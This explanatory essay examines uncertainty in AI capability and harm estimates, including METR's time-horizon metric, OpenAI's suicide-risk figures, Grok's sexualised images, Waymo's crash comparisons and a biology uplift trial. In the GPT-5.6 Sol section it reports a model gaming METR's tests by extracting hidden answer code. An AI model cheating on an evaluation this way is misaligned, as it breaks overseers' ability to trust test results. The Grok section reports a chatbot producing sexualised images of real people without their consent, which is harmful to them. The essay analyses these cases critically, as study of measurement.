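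Weak elicitation is different because it errs only towards understating what a model can do. A confidence interval around Astra's 62.7% would describe only its performance with the Standard harness. If the score is still climbing when the testers run out of time or money, they should report it as a lower bound.

Finally, a test may not measure what its name implies. According to NIST, many evaluators do not state precisely what they measured, let alone whether the measurement is valid. A well-known AI chart shows how all these problems can occur together in one figure.

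### METR's time horizon

The chart comes from METR, the nonprofit that measured the pace of development at Anthropic. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced its main measure, the 50% time horizon, which is how long humans take to do tasks that a model completes half the time.

METR first pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. Where it has no reliable times, it generally asks an expert for an estimate. Then the AI model attempts each task several times, and METR marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. Last, it fits a curve for the probability of success on a task that takes a human time t:

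$$p = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

When t equals h, the probability is one half, so h is the time horizon. The other quantity, β, sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. With an h of 12 hours and a β of 0.6, values close to those for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the formula gives the model a 50% chance of success on a 12-hour task, but an 80% chance only on tasks of about 70 minutes. A headline about a "12-hour" model omits the 70-minute figure. It can also mislead readers into thinking that the model can work alone for 12 hours, when the 12 hours describes how difficult the tasks are. In January 2026, one of the original paper's main authors complained in a METR post on the measure's limitations that many people overstate its precision.

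METR calculates its intervals with a bootstrap. It draws families of related tasks at random from the original set, with repeats allowed, then tasks within each family, then attempts at each task. It fits the curve to the resampled data, repeats this many times, and takes the range that covers most of the results. Drawing by family accounts for the grouping of related tasks.

The intervals are wide mainly because long tasks are scarce. The set that METR introduced in January has 228 tasks, but only 31 take a person eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for just five of those. Increasing the number of long tasks from 14 to 31 lowered the upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. Since May, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has carried a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

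The bootstrap treats the human times as exact, although they contain error. METR's statistical review *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (March 2026) finds that 80% of individual timings fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. METR is more likely to have overestimated the lengths of the tasks that look longest, which inflates the strongest models' horizons. A rough correction lowers these horizons by about 30%, but the right correction could be anywhere from zero to 60%.

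The same review explains a mistake that METR had fixed on 3 March. METR's fitting method contained a penalty on β, which made every curve a little too flat. A strong model passes most of the short tasks and has few long ones to fail, so the short tasks largely determine its curve. A flatter curve reaches 50% at a longer task length, which makes the horizon too high. Removing the penalty cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and changed older ones less, so the fix made progress look slightly slower.

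Because of this sensitivity, improving a model's results can lower its horizon. Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes fails tasks that take a person only a few minutes. When the review changed all the model's failures on tasks under 15 minutes to successes, its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because the curve no longer had to flatten to fit those failures.

No single choice of method is obviously correct, so the review tried several. For Opus 4.6 they gave these results:

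| Analysis choice | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| METR's standard method, after the March fix | 11 h 59 min |
| One steepness for all models | about 8 h 20 min |
| Correction for noisy task lengths | 7 h 38 min |
| Unpublished tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Unpublished tasks only, with the noise correction | 5 h 20 min |

Every alternative in the table is below METR's headline figure, although reasonable choices generally give results inside its published intervals. An interval alone doesn't show this pattern, and readers would assume that the truth is about as likely to lie above the estimate as below it. The version with one steepness for all models also predicted results on unseen tasks better than the standard method did. This evidence, which METR supplied, gives sceptics a good argument that the headline figure is too high. However, the review's alternatives often raise the 80% horizon,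 so they don't all make the models look weaker.

### GPT-5.6 Sol

In June, METR had to decide how to score GPT-5.6 Sol, which had cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with its usual harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR's (2026) report on the model gives three results.

METR normally counts a cheating attempt as a failure, which gave Sol a horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval of 5 to 40 hours. Discarding those attempts gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, because it left no data for several of the most informative long tasks. Counting the attempts as successes gave more than 270 hours.

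The three treatments measure different things. Counting the cheating attempts as failures measures how often Sol does the work as instructed. This may understate Sol's ability, since a model that cheats on a task might have been able to do it honestly. Discarding the attempts avoids guessing what would have happened, but it doesn't remove tasks at random. Counting them as successes measures how often Sol satisfies the scoring software by any means. That matters to someone worried about a model that finds loopholes, but copying an answer in a minute is no evidence that a model can do a week's work.

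The interval of 5 to 40 hours contains neither of the other two estimates. It reflects chance in which tasks were used under a fixed scoring rule, but changing the scoring rule moved the result by a factor of more than 20. METR said it considered none of the three figures robust. It still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research, based on other test scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend.

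### Whether the horizon measures real work

Reanalysing METR's data cannot show that its tasks resemble ordinary jobs. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that the tasks are contrived and that the human comparison rests on a small, biased sample of people. METR concedes much of the first point. Its tasks are self-contained and a computer can mark them, and it has found that models do substantially worse when it judges their work as a whole.

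OpenAI's *Research acceleration* update of November gives some idea of the gap between benchmark results and real research. It estimates that in October agents completed 46% of the company's research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data like these to argue that extrapolations from METR's chart badly overestimate what AI can do in real research. The comparison is loose, because OpenAI estimated both the success rates and the task lengths, and its tasks come from a working laboratory, where people have background knowledge that METR's tasks are designed not to require. Naam's objection is strong against reading the chart as a forecast for whole jobs, but much weaker against the narrower claim that models have improved rapidly at well-specified software tasks.

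METR has started to test for the difference. Its 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the resulting evaluations useful.

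### One result for each defensible choice

METR's report on Sol suggests that any publisher should give the result under each defensible analysis choice, with an interval for each. Before seeing the data, the publisher should list these choices and say which one will produce the headline result, so that it can't pick the most favourable one afterwards.

The results should stay separate. Averaging 11, 71 and 270 hours would be meaningless, because the three scoring rules are not a random sample of possible rules. Readers need to know which conclusions hold under every rule. The claim that Sol's horizon is at least five hours roughly holds under all three, judging by the lower ends of the two intervals METR gives. The claim that it is over 100 hours holds only if cheating counts as success.

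A publisher could abuse the rule by filling its list with choices that hardly matter, which would make almost any estimate look solid. METR found several such choices in its review. For example, dropping the extra weight it gives to varied tasks moved the horizon by less than 10%. Asking critics to nominate choices in advance helps, but releasing the result of every run is better, because critics can then try choices that the publisher left out. METR publishes its analysis code and data for the time horizon but keeps most of the tasks private.

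The range of reported scores should include only those that come from defensible scoring choices. A wrong answer key or a faulty penalty term is a mistake, so the publisher should correct it, as METR and Epoch did, and keep the old figure on record with the reason for the change. Including the mistaken result would only widen the range. People disagree about how to score a model that cheats because they disagree about what the test is for, and a publisher that reports only one score makes that choice for the reader.

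## How to estimate harm that has already happened

Nobody has a complete list of the harms AI has caused outside the laboratory, whereas the designer of an evaluation chooses the questions and knows how many there are. Many victims never report the harm, some reports are mistaken, and it is often unclear whether the same thing would have happened without AI. The publisher of a harm estimate has to fill these gaps with assumptions, and a sceptic can dispute every one of them.

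### The parts of a harm estimate

Suppose a bank wants to know how many of its customers lost money last year to callers who used AI to imitate a relative's voice. (The figures here are fictitious.) It first defines the harm as lost money, which leaves out failed attempts and the distress they cause. Then it counts the complaints that fit the definition and finds 400. It also needs the number of customers exposed, here two million, because 400 victims among ten thousand customers would be a far worse problem.

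The count contains detection error. Investigators find that 100 of the complaints involve human impostors who used no AI. A survey suggests that only half of the victims of AI impersonation complain, so the remaining 300 complaints represent about 600 victims, or three in every 10,000 customers.

The last part is the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the AI system. Some victims would have fallen for a human impostor anyway. If that is true of 240 of the 600, AI accounts for the other 360. In general, if N people are exposed, a share p₁ of them suffers the harm, and a share p₀ would have suffered it without AI, then

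$$\text{harm due to AI} = N\,(p_1 - p_0)$$

Usually p₀ is the hardest of these to estimate, because nobody can observe the same people in a world without AI. Researchers have to use a substitute, such as an earlier period or a similar group that doesn't use AI.

The bank could defend publishing 400, 600 or 360, provided it states which one it is using. The 600 is useful to the bank because it is the number of customers who need help, while the 360 is more useful to a legislator considering restrictions on voice software. A campaigner and a software company could each choose the number they liked without lying.

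### GATHER

Health statisticians have worked with this kind of uncertainty for much longer. Many countries don't register every death, so the World Health Organization and university groups use surveys and statistical models to estimate deaths from causes such as malaria. Their estimates sometimes differ. In 2016, Stevens, Alkema and colleagues published the *Guidelines for Accurate and Transparent Health Estimates Reporting* (GATHER), a checklist of 18 items that publishers of global health estimates should disclose.

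The first items cover what is being estimated, for which population and period, and how the work was funded. The next items cover how the researchers found their data, what they left out and why, and which sources are likely to be biased. The publisher should supply the data in a file that others can use, such as a spreadsheet. If it can't for legal or ethical reasons, it should name whoever holds the data.

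Under GATHER, the publisher should describe every step of the analysis, including the formulas, and give access to the computer code. It must report how the results change under other assumptions and which sources of uncertainty its intervals include and omit. Stating those sources would improve most of the figures in this section. The publisher should also discuss the limitations and explain any change from its earlier estimates.

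Like STREAM, GATHER governs reporting and can't guarantee a good estimate. None of its 18 items covers what would have happened without the cause in question, so a publisher of AI harm estimates would have to add that.

### OpenAI's figure on suicidal planning

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent in their conversations. The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* applies that share to 800 million weekly users, which gives 1.2 million people.

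OpenAI can't read hundreds of millions of conversations by hand, so it relies on an automated system to flag them. Such a system makes two kinds of mistake. Its sensitivity is the share of real cases that it flags, and its specificity is the share of non-cases that it correctly leaves alone. If the true share of cases is p, the flagged share consists of the real cases it catches plus the false alarms:

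$$\text{flagged share} = p \times \text{sensitivity} + (1-p)(1-\text{specificity})$$

Solving for p gives a correction that epidemiologists have used since Rogan and Gladen described it in 1978:

$$\text{true share} = \frac{\text{flagged share} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

OpenAI doesn't disclose its system's sensitivity or specificity. Nor does it say whether the 0.15% is the raw flagged share or a corrected one. Assume that it is the raw share and that the system catches 80% of real cases. The answer then depends almost entirely on the specificity:

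| Assumed specificity | True share of weekly users | People, out of 800 million |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.19% | 1.5 million |
| 99.95% | 0.125% | 1 million |
| 99.9% | 0.06% | 500,000 |
| 99.8% | no usable estimate | – |

In the last row, false alarms alone would flag 0.2% of users, which is more than the 0.15% the system flagged in total. The formula returns a negative share, a sign that the assumed specificity and the flagged share can't both be right. In the row above, two-thirds of the people flagged would be false alarms, even though the specificity is 99.9%.

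This is because real cases are so rare. In a footnote, OpenAI compares the problem to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. If the test is right 99% of the time for both the sick and the healthy, in a population of a million it will find 99 of the 100 sick people and wrongly flag about 10,000 healthy ones.

False flags inflate a count of users more than a count of messages, because someone who sends 50 messages in a week has 50 chances to be wrongly flagged. If the system wrongly flags one harmless message in 10,000, and the mistakes are independent, about 0.5% of such users would get at least one false flag. OpenAI's separate estimate that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent doesn't solve this problem, because it includes implicit signs as well as explicit ones.

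The 0.15% could be too high or too low. It is too low if the system misses more than 20% of cases and raises few false alarms. OpenAI warned that small differences in measurement could change the numbers significantly, and that it might revise them materially. It also noted that its categories overlap, so readers shouldn't add the 0.15% to the 0.07% of users with possible signs of psychosis or mania. These warnings are candid, but readers can't use them to work out how far the figure could move.

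Testing the system is laborious but possible. Clinicians could read a few hundred flagged conversations to see how many are real cases. Finding missed cases takes longer. In the 99.9% row, the system misses one user in about 8,000, so clinicians would have to review thousands of unflagged accounts to find one. OpenAI could publish the results without the conversations, and an outside auditor could check them.

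Steven Adler, who once led work on product safety at OpenAI, complained in the *New York Times* that the company had given no comparison with earlier months. He asked it to publish figures regularly, as some social media companies do. A trend would be easier to trust than a single estimate if the measurement system's errors stayed constant. However, OpenAI expects to keep changing its definitions and tools and says that future measurements may not be comparable. To compare results over time, it would have to run the old system alongside the new one for a while.

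Even a perfect count wouldn't measure the harm from ChatGPT, because people had suicidal thoughts before chatbots existed, and some may have confided in ChatGPT and been better off for it. A harm estimate would need to establish how many people received a bad response and what happened to them afterwards. OpenAI says its update cut the rate of responses that fell short of its standards in this area by about 65%, but it doesn't give the starting rate. A fall from 10% to 3.5% would leave ten times as many bad responses as a fall from 1% to 0.35%. The ratings are also uncertain, since the clinicians who judged the responses for OpenAI agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

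### Grok's sexualised images

In the OpenAI case, the company that owns the data made the estimate, but outsiders had to make it for Grok, the chatbot built by Elon Musk's company xAI. In late December 2025, users of Musk's social network X began asking Grok to undress people in photographs, and Grok posted the results publicly. Two estimates of the scale appeared on 22 January. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, published one in *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026). The *New York Times* published the other in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026).

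| | Center for Countering Digital Hate | Conger and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 29 December to 8 January | 31 December to 8 January |
| All images Grok posted | 4.6 million | 4.4 million |
| Images analysed | random sample of 20,000 | 525,000, from 1 to 7 January |
| What they counted | sexualised images of anyone | sexualised images of women |
| Share | 65% | at least 41% |
| Estimate | 3.0 million | at least 1.8 million |

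Both teams used AI to classify the images. Conger and colleagues had one model find the images that contained women and another judge whether those were sexual. They checked a selection by hand but don't give an error rate. The campaign group reports an F1 score of 95% for its classifier. The F1 score combines precision (the share of flagged images that really are sexualised) and recall (another name for sensitivity).

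With a sample of 20,000, sampling error is only about 30,000 images either side of three million. Detection error could be ten times larger. An F1 score of 95% could mean perfect recall and about 90% precision, which would make the true total 2.7 million, or perfect precision and about 90% recall, which would make it 3.3 million. These limits assume that the classifier did as well on the sample as in the group's tests. The headline would still be roughly right in either case, but "about three million" is a better description than the 3,002,712 in the group's table.

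The estimate for children is much less precise. The group found 101 sexualised images of people who were clearly under 18 and scaled this up to 23,338. Chance variation in a count of 101 gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. Manual review should have removed most false alarms, but it could not correct for images that the AI-assisted search had missed. The researchers also tried to avoid viewing illegal material, so the count may leave out some of the worst images.

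The more serious objections concern the definition of "sexualised". The group counted people in underwear or swimwear, along with those in sexual positions. A photograph of an adult in a bikini would qualify even if she had asked for it herself. The researchers didn't collect the prompts or the original pictures, and they say they can't tell how many images lacked consent or were already sexualised. Belanger (2026) warned in *Asking Grok to delete fake nudes may force victims to sue* that the total "may be inflated". She also wrote that perhaps millions of people were harmed, but that doesn't follow from either estimate because one person can appear in many images.

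Later accounts soon dropped this qualification. The OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026), an AI-written entry in a database of incidents, describes all three million images as non-consensual. heise online's *Analyses* calls them deepfakes, although some may not depict a real person. The campaign group's original report makes neither claim, but a reader who hasn't checked it might wrongly blame the group for the exaggeration.

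Other researchers examined what users had asked for. A doctoral researcher at Trinity College Dublin collected about 500 posts and found that nearly three-quarters were requests for non-consensual images of real women or minors, the Guardian reported. *Grok'd*, by the Centre for Information Resilience, analysed 1,625 requests for abusive images and found that 72% concerned women. These studies are good evidence that non-consensual use was common. But it would be wrong to estimate the total by taking three-quarters of three million, because the posts were not a random sample of Grok's output. The centre selected only abusive requests, so its figures can't show how common abuse was.

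Inconsistent units can also make estimates hard to compare. Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses* reports that the researcher Genevieve Oh counted 6,700 sexually suggestive images in 24 hours, whereas Bloomberg had reported 6,700 an hour. The campaign group's estimate, about 11,400 an hour, is about 1.7 times Oh's figure if Bloomberg is right and about 40 times if Indicator is. Indicator also cites the detection company Copyleaks, which saw roughly one non-consensual sexualised image a minute on 31 December. That rate doesn't necessarily contradict the campaign group's 190 a minute, because it covers only the images Copyleaks observed, on one day, under a narrower definition.

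Sceptics have good reason to look closely at the Center for Countering Digital Hate as a source. Musk sued the group in 2023 over its research on hate speech. A judge dismissed the case, and an appeal was pending in January, according to Conger and colleagues. The group's chief executive, Imran Ahmed, called Grok a "child-porn generator" in an interview with Klasfeld (2026) in *Saturday Rewind*. Klasfeld also describes the State Department's attempt to deport Ahmed over his work. Ahmed is not a neutral observer, so the newspaper's estimate is valuable because readers who distrust the campaigners can ignore them and still use the newspaper's figure of 1.8 million. The two results don't conflict, because the newspaper counted only women and chose a cautious method.

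The newspaper also provides a rough counterfactual. Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before Musk promoted the feature, and more than 4.4 million in the nine days after. Even if all the earlier images were sexualised, the later period had about 1.5 million more sexualised images of women. If Grok had refused, some users might have turned to other "nudifying" tools, but they could hardly have posted the results on this scale. Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for such material, held 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023.

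X and xAI did not answer the newspaper's request for comment. Musk said he was "not aware of any naked underage images", The Independent reports in *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*. His statement doesn't contradict the estimate, which included children in bikinis. *Elon Musk Trained Grok Users to Expect Sexual Deepfakes* (Novak, 2026) reports that xAI called Grok a "neutral tool, subject to user control" in a lawsuit against a user in July. That argument is about who is to blame and doesn't dispute the estimate.

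X is best placed to correct the estimates because it can match each image to its prompt and to the original photograph. Outsiders can no longer repeat the campaign group's count of sexualised images of children from the site, because only 29% of those images were still online on 15 January, according to The Independent. Collecting posts automatically also carries a legal risk. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Federal Judge Dismisses Elon Musk’s X Corp.’s Lawsuit Against Nonprofit Researchers* says that X's suit accused the campaign group of breaching its terms of service in this way. In *Sexualized images on X*, Marsh says that X blocked research by his organisation, AlgorithmWatch, into similar images. The campaign group can't lawfully publish sexual images of children, but it could publish the address, date and classification of every other image in its sample so that critics could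 apply a stricter definition.

### Child-abuse reports and training data

American law requires online companies to report child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) when they become aware of it. Reports linked to generative AI rose from thousands in the first half of 2024 to hundreds of thousands in the first half of 2025. A reader could easily conclude that AI systems were producing abusive images at a far higher rate.

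Most of the increase came from Amazon's scans of AI training data. Bloomberg reported in January 2026 that the great majority of the year's AI-related reports came from Amazon, which had scanned material gathered from outside sources. The scans looked for matches with known abuse images. The reports were "AI-related" because Amazon planned to train AI models on the material, though most of the images were not made by AI.

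Amazon said it had deliberately set the scan to flag too much, which would produce many false alarms, and that it removed what it found before training. NCMEC objected that the reports were of little use to the police because Amazon hadn't told it where the material came from. Flagging too much may make sense for a company that wants to keep abuse images out of a model, but the resulting count is a poor statistic.

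The images were already in circulation before Amazon looked, so p₁ and p₀ in the formula are nearly equal for most of these reports. Their presence in training data could still cause harm, because a model trained on them could learn to imitate them. *AI CSAM Report 2026* (2026), from the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds and removes abuse material, argues that such imitation victimises survivors again. This is a different harm from a user generating a new image, but a single total combines the two. NCMEC's count would be far more informative if it separated AI-generated images, users' attempts to generate them, and known images found in training data.

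A rising count can also mean that companies are looking harder. xAI told the court in July that it reports abuse material to NCMEC. A rival that never scanned its own service would send fewer reports and appear safer. Anyone comparing companies therefore needs to know how many reports each one sent, how much it scanned and how it scanned.

The charity's own figures avoid part of this problem. According to IWF's *Our Methodology and Data Standards*, it assesses every image and video against the criminal threshold before recording it, so a wide automatic scan can't inflate the count in the same way. IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026) reports that the charity judged 8,029 AI-generated images and videos to be realistic child sexual abuse in 2025. The charity identified 3,443 AI-generated abuse videos that year, compared with 13 in 2024.

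These counts of what the charity found are a credible minimum. They don't estimate how much exists, because nobody knows what share of the internet its analysts reached or whether they searched the same places in both years. The charity calculated the 26,385% increase correctly, but because the starting figure was 13, the percentage mostly reflects how rare such videos had been. The charity notes that AI material is still a relatively small proportion of all the reports it handles.

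### Waymo and the choice of human driver

Counting crashes is the easy part of estimating harm from Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet. A federal order requires Waymo to report crashes to the American road-safety regulator, and the company publishes downloadable data on its crashes, its mileage and the human crash rates it uses for comparison. Waymo says its cars have far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers would have had in the same cities. Its researchers have described their methods in peer-reviewed journals.

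The dispute is about p₀, the number of crashes there would have been if people had driven those miles. Waymo has to report even minor collisions, but human drivers often don't report theirs to the police. Comparing Waymo's crashes with police records would be unfair to Waymo, so its researchers adjust some of the human rates upwards. That adjustment is an estimate, and a sceptic may suspect it is too large. Crashes that set off an airbag are a better test because they are less likely to go unreported.

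Critics also ask which drivers belong in the comparison. The average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or driving old cars without automatic brakes. That is too low a standard if a Waymo ride replaces one with a sober professional in a recent car, but about right if driverless cars eventually replace ordinary motorists. Location also matters, because a mile in a crowded city centre is more dangerous than one in a quiet suburb, and Waymo's cars don't drive the same mix of streets as everyone else.

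A fictitious example shows how much depends on these choices. Suppose a driverless fleet has one injury crash per million miles.

| Human comparison | Injury crashes per million miles | The fleet's rate is lower by |
|---|---|---|
| Professional drivers in recent cars | 1.5 | 33% |
| All drivers, police records only | 2.0 | 50% |
| All drivers, if police records miss a third of crashes | 3.0 | 67% |
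| The same, on the streets the fleet uses | 4.0 | 75% |

The fleet looks safer than people in every row, but how much safer depends on the comparison. The publisher should give all the rows, for the same reason that METR gave three results for a model that cheated.

No choice of comparison can make up for a shortage of data on deaths. If human drivers cause one death per 100 million miles, a driverless fleet must drive about 300 million miles without a death to show, by the rule of three, that its rate is probably lower. A company with fewer miles can have strong evidence about injuries and almost none about deaths. Philip Koopman, an engineer who studies the safety of driverless cars, has long warned against treating evidence about injuries as proof about deaths.

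Waymo has a strong interest in a favourable result, but critics can check much of its work. Someone who thinks Waymo's figure for the human crash rate is too high can substitute another and recalculate the result in minutes. The mileage is harder to check because it comes from Waymo's own records, and every crash rate the company publishes depends on it.

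## How to estimate the risk of harm that has not yet happened

Waymo's critics can recalculate its figures because the crashes have already happened. A risk estimate concerns events that may never happen, so its publisher has none to count. The publisher can instead split the risk into parts that people can measure, or at least argue about, one at a time.

### A worked example

"The risk from AI" is too vague to estimate, so the analyst starts with one scenario. Suppose that criminal gangs break into hospital computers, encrypt the files and demand payment. (All the figures in this example are fictitious.) The harm depends on four factors:

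$$\text{expected yearly harm} = \text{actors} \times \text{attempts per actor} \times \text{chance of success} \times \text{damage per success}$$

The analyst gives each factor two values, one for a world in which the gangs don't use AI and one for a world in which they do. Police records might supply the number of gangs, and insurance claims might supply the amount of damage. Nobody has data on how often gangs will succeed with next year's AI models, so experts have to estimate that.

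| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 50 | 50 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 2 | 3 |
| Chance of success | 5% | 8% |
| Damage per success | $4 million | $4 million |
| Expected yearly harm | $20 million | $48 million |

Without AI, the gangs make 100 attempts a year and succeed five times. With AI, they make 150 attempts and succeed twelve times, which raises expected annual losses by $28 million, from $20 million to $48 million. The $48 million is a long-run average. In a single year the gangs could easily succeed six times or eighteen, so one year's losses would not show whether the estimate was right.

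An attack usually takes several steps, and small errors in estimating each step compound. If an attack has four steps, it works about 5% of the time when each step works 47% of the time, and about 8% of the time when each step works 53% of the time. An expert who estimates 53% for each step when the true figure is 47% therefore overstates the expected harm by about 60%.

Now suppose the analyst knows each factor only to within a factor of two, so that the 50 gangs could be 25 or 100. If the four errors are independent, they partly cancel. On a logarithmic scale, where multiplication becomes addition, they combine in the same way as standard errors:

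$$\sqrt{4 \times (\ln 2)^2} = 2\ln 2 = \ln 4$$

The product is therefore uncertain by a factor of about four, which gives a range of $12 million to $192 million. But the errors may not be independent. An analyst who overrates criminals in general will set all four factors too high, and if each is too high by a factor of two, the product is too high by a factor of 16.

The ratio between the two worlds' totals is more reliable than either total. Both totals use the same number of gangs and the same damage per success, so errors in those figures cancel when the analyst divides one total by the other. The claim that AI multiplies the harm by 2.4 depends only on the attempts and the success rates. A sceptic who doubts the number of gangs or the damage per success could therefore reject the $48 million estimate and still accept the ratio.

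Analysts work out the range by Monte Carlo simulation. A computer picks a random value for each of the four factors from its range, multiplies them, and repeats this thousands of times. The spread of the results shows how uncertain the total is. The method can also handle lopsided ranges, and factors that rise together if the analyst specifies how they are related.

The average result of such a simulation is usually higher than the middle result, because a few very large results pull it up. If the ranges in the example cover 95% of the possibilities, the middle result is $48 million but the average is about $62 million. A publisher has to state which it is reporting.

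### SaferAI's models of cyber misuse

A team led by SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, has published nine models of this kind. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) covers attacks from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. The models use the same four factors as the example and measure all harm in dollars.

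To estimate the chance that an attack succeeds, they split it into steps drawn from MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of hackers' tactics, and assume that the attacker must succeed at every step. The baseline figures, for a world without AI, come from police forces, security companies, government agencies and the trade press. A cybersecurity expert reviewed each baseline.

The team used two benchmarks, each with 40 hacking tasks, to link the estimate to AI capabilities. They picked tasks of increasing difficulty and asked how each factor would change if attackers had an AI system that could do that task and all the easier ones. The answers turn a benchmark score into an estimate of harm, so anyone can update the estimate when a better model appears.

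Murray and colleagues put these questions to human experts for only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies. They approached 43 people, and nine agreed to take part. For each factor, the experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between those two. They then used a version of the Delphi method, discussing their reasons in an online workshop before answering again.

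Collecting estimates from human experts was slow, because one scenario required 50 sets of estimates from each expert. For the other eight scenarios, the team used a language model to play five invented cybersecurity experts. Both the human and simulated experts estimated the ransomware scenario, and the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average. But the simulated experts' estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower, and the humans' estimate of the total added risk was in some cases more than ten times as large.

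Nobody knows which group was closer to the truth. The humans made odd mistakes too. One estimated a factor at a third of its value without AI, apparently because they overlooked the baseline. Another gave the same answer however hard the benchmark task was.

Murray and colleagues found that AI, as of October 2025, raised the risk in seven of the nine scenarios. That count is weaker evidence than it looks, because they chose only scenarios in which they expected AI to help attackers. They also assumed that attackers could use all of the AI's capabilities without being limited by safeguards. They call their results illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers to make decisions.

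An outsider can rerun part of this estimate. The appendices contain the full baseline for the ransomware scenario, its values with AI, and the experts' reasons, so a critic who thinks a value is wrong can replace it and redo the multiplication. The code for the simulated experts had been promised but not released when the paper came out. Nobody can rerun nine people's judgement, and a different nine might have given very different numbers.

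Murray and colleagues argue that specific numbers let experts find out exactly where they disagree, which a verdict of "high risk" does not. The numbers are therefore worth publishing even if they are wrong. For example, critics of AI 2027, a well-known forecast of superhuman AI, were able to criticise its model in detail because it was published.

A publisher can lose much of the uncertainty when it combines its experts' answers. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that disagreement between experts explained about half of the variation in forecasts about AI, and each expert's own uncertainty explained the rest. A publisher that reports only how far the best guesses differ leaves out each expert's own uncertainty. Murray and colleagues avoid this by drawing all the factors in each simulated result from one expert's ranges, then repeating this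 across the experts.

### What a trial with 153 novices found

An experiment can replace some of this guesswork. The chance of success is the factor researchers can test most directly, by giving some people an AI system, withholding it from others and comparing the results. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports such an experiment on the laboratory skills needed to make a virus from its genetic sequence.

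Researchers recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Nobody taught the participants any techniques or told them which materials to use. The core task was to grow cells, assemble DNA and produce a harmless virus.

Four people with AI completed the core task (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. "No effect found" describes this result fairly, but the interval is also consistent with AI multiplying the success rate by two and a half or cutting it by three-quarters. If two more people in the AI group had succeeded, that group would have had the higher success rate.

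The trial was too small to reliably detect an effect on such a rare outcome. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Other results from the trial point towards some benefit from AI. In the AI group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% in the other group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 smaller steps tracked. The researchers pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI makes success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with an interval of 0.74 to 2.62. The model's estimate for the core task as a whole was 1.32 times.

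Hong and colleagues ran the pooled analysis after seeing how few people finished, so a sceptic can reasonably give it less weight than the main result. Even so, a company that cites this trial for "no significant uplift" and a campaigner who cites it for "could more than double the chance of success" would both be quoting it correctly, but each would mislead readers by leaving out the rest of the interval.

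Someone building a risk model should use the whole range of the pooled estimate. If novices would succeed at a task 5% of the time without AI, that range puts their chance with AI between 3.7% and 13.1%. Entering 5% both with and without AI, because the trial found no effect, would treat a lack of evidence as evidence of safety. The model also needs estimates of how many people would try to make a weapon and how much damage they would do, which the trial didn't measure. The participants also had a fully equipped laboratory, which an attacker would need to find or build.

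Sceptics can check much of the trial's design. The researchers registered the main outcome before the work began and used a public source of random numbers to assign people to groups, so outsiders could verify that nobody had rigged the assignment. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group they came from. The team lowered the threshold for producing enough virus after the study ended, but before it knew who had used AI. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body, helped pay for the trial and had a seat on the board that approved publication. According to Hong and colleagues, the funders had no authority over the design.

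The result is partly out of date. Participants used models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, with GPT-5 becoming available only partway through. These models often gave them wrong DNA sequences, a weakness that specialised biology systems had reduced by the time the paper appeared. Participants also had only four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of those with access never uploaded an image. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case for the most advanced systems.

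Laboratory work also takes practised manual skill, and better models may not remove this obstacle. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any AI model. Finding out how much manual skill still matters would take another trial with newer models.

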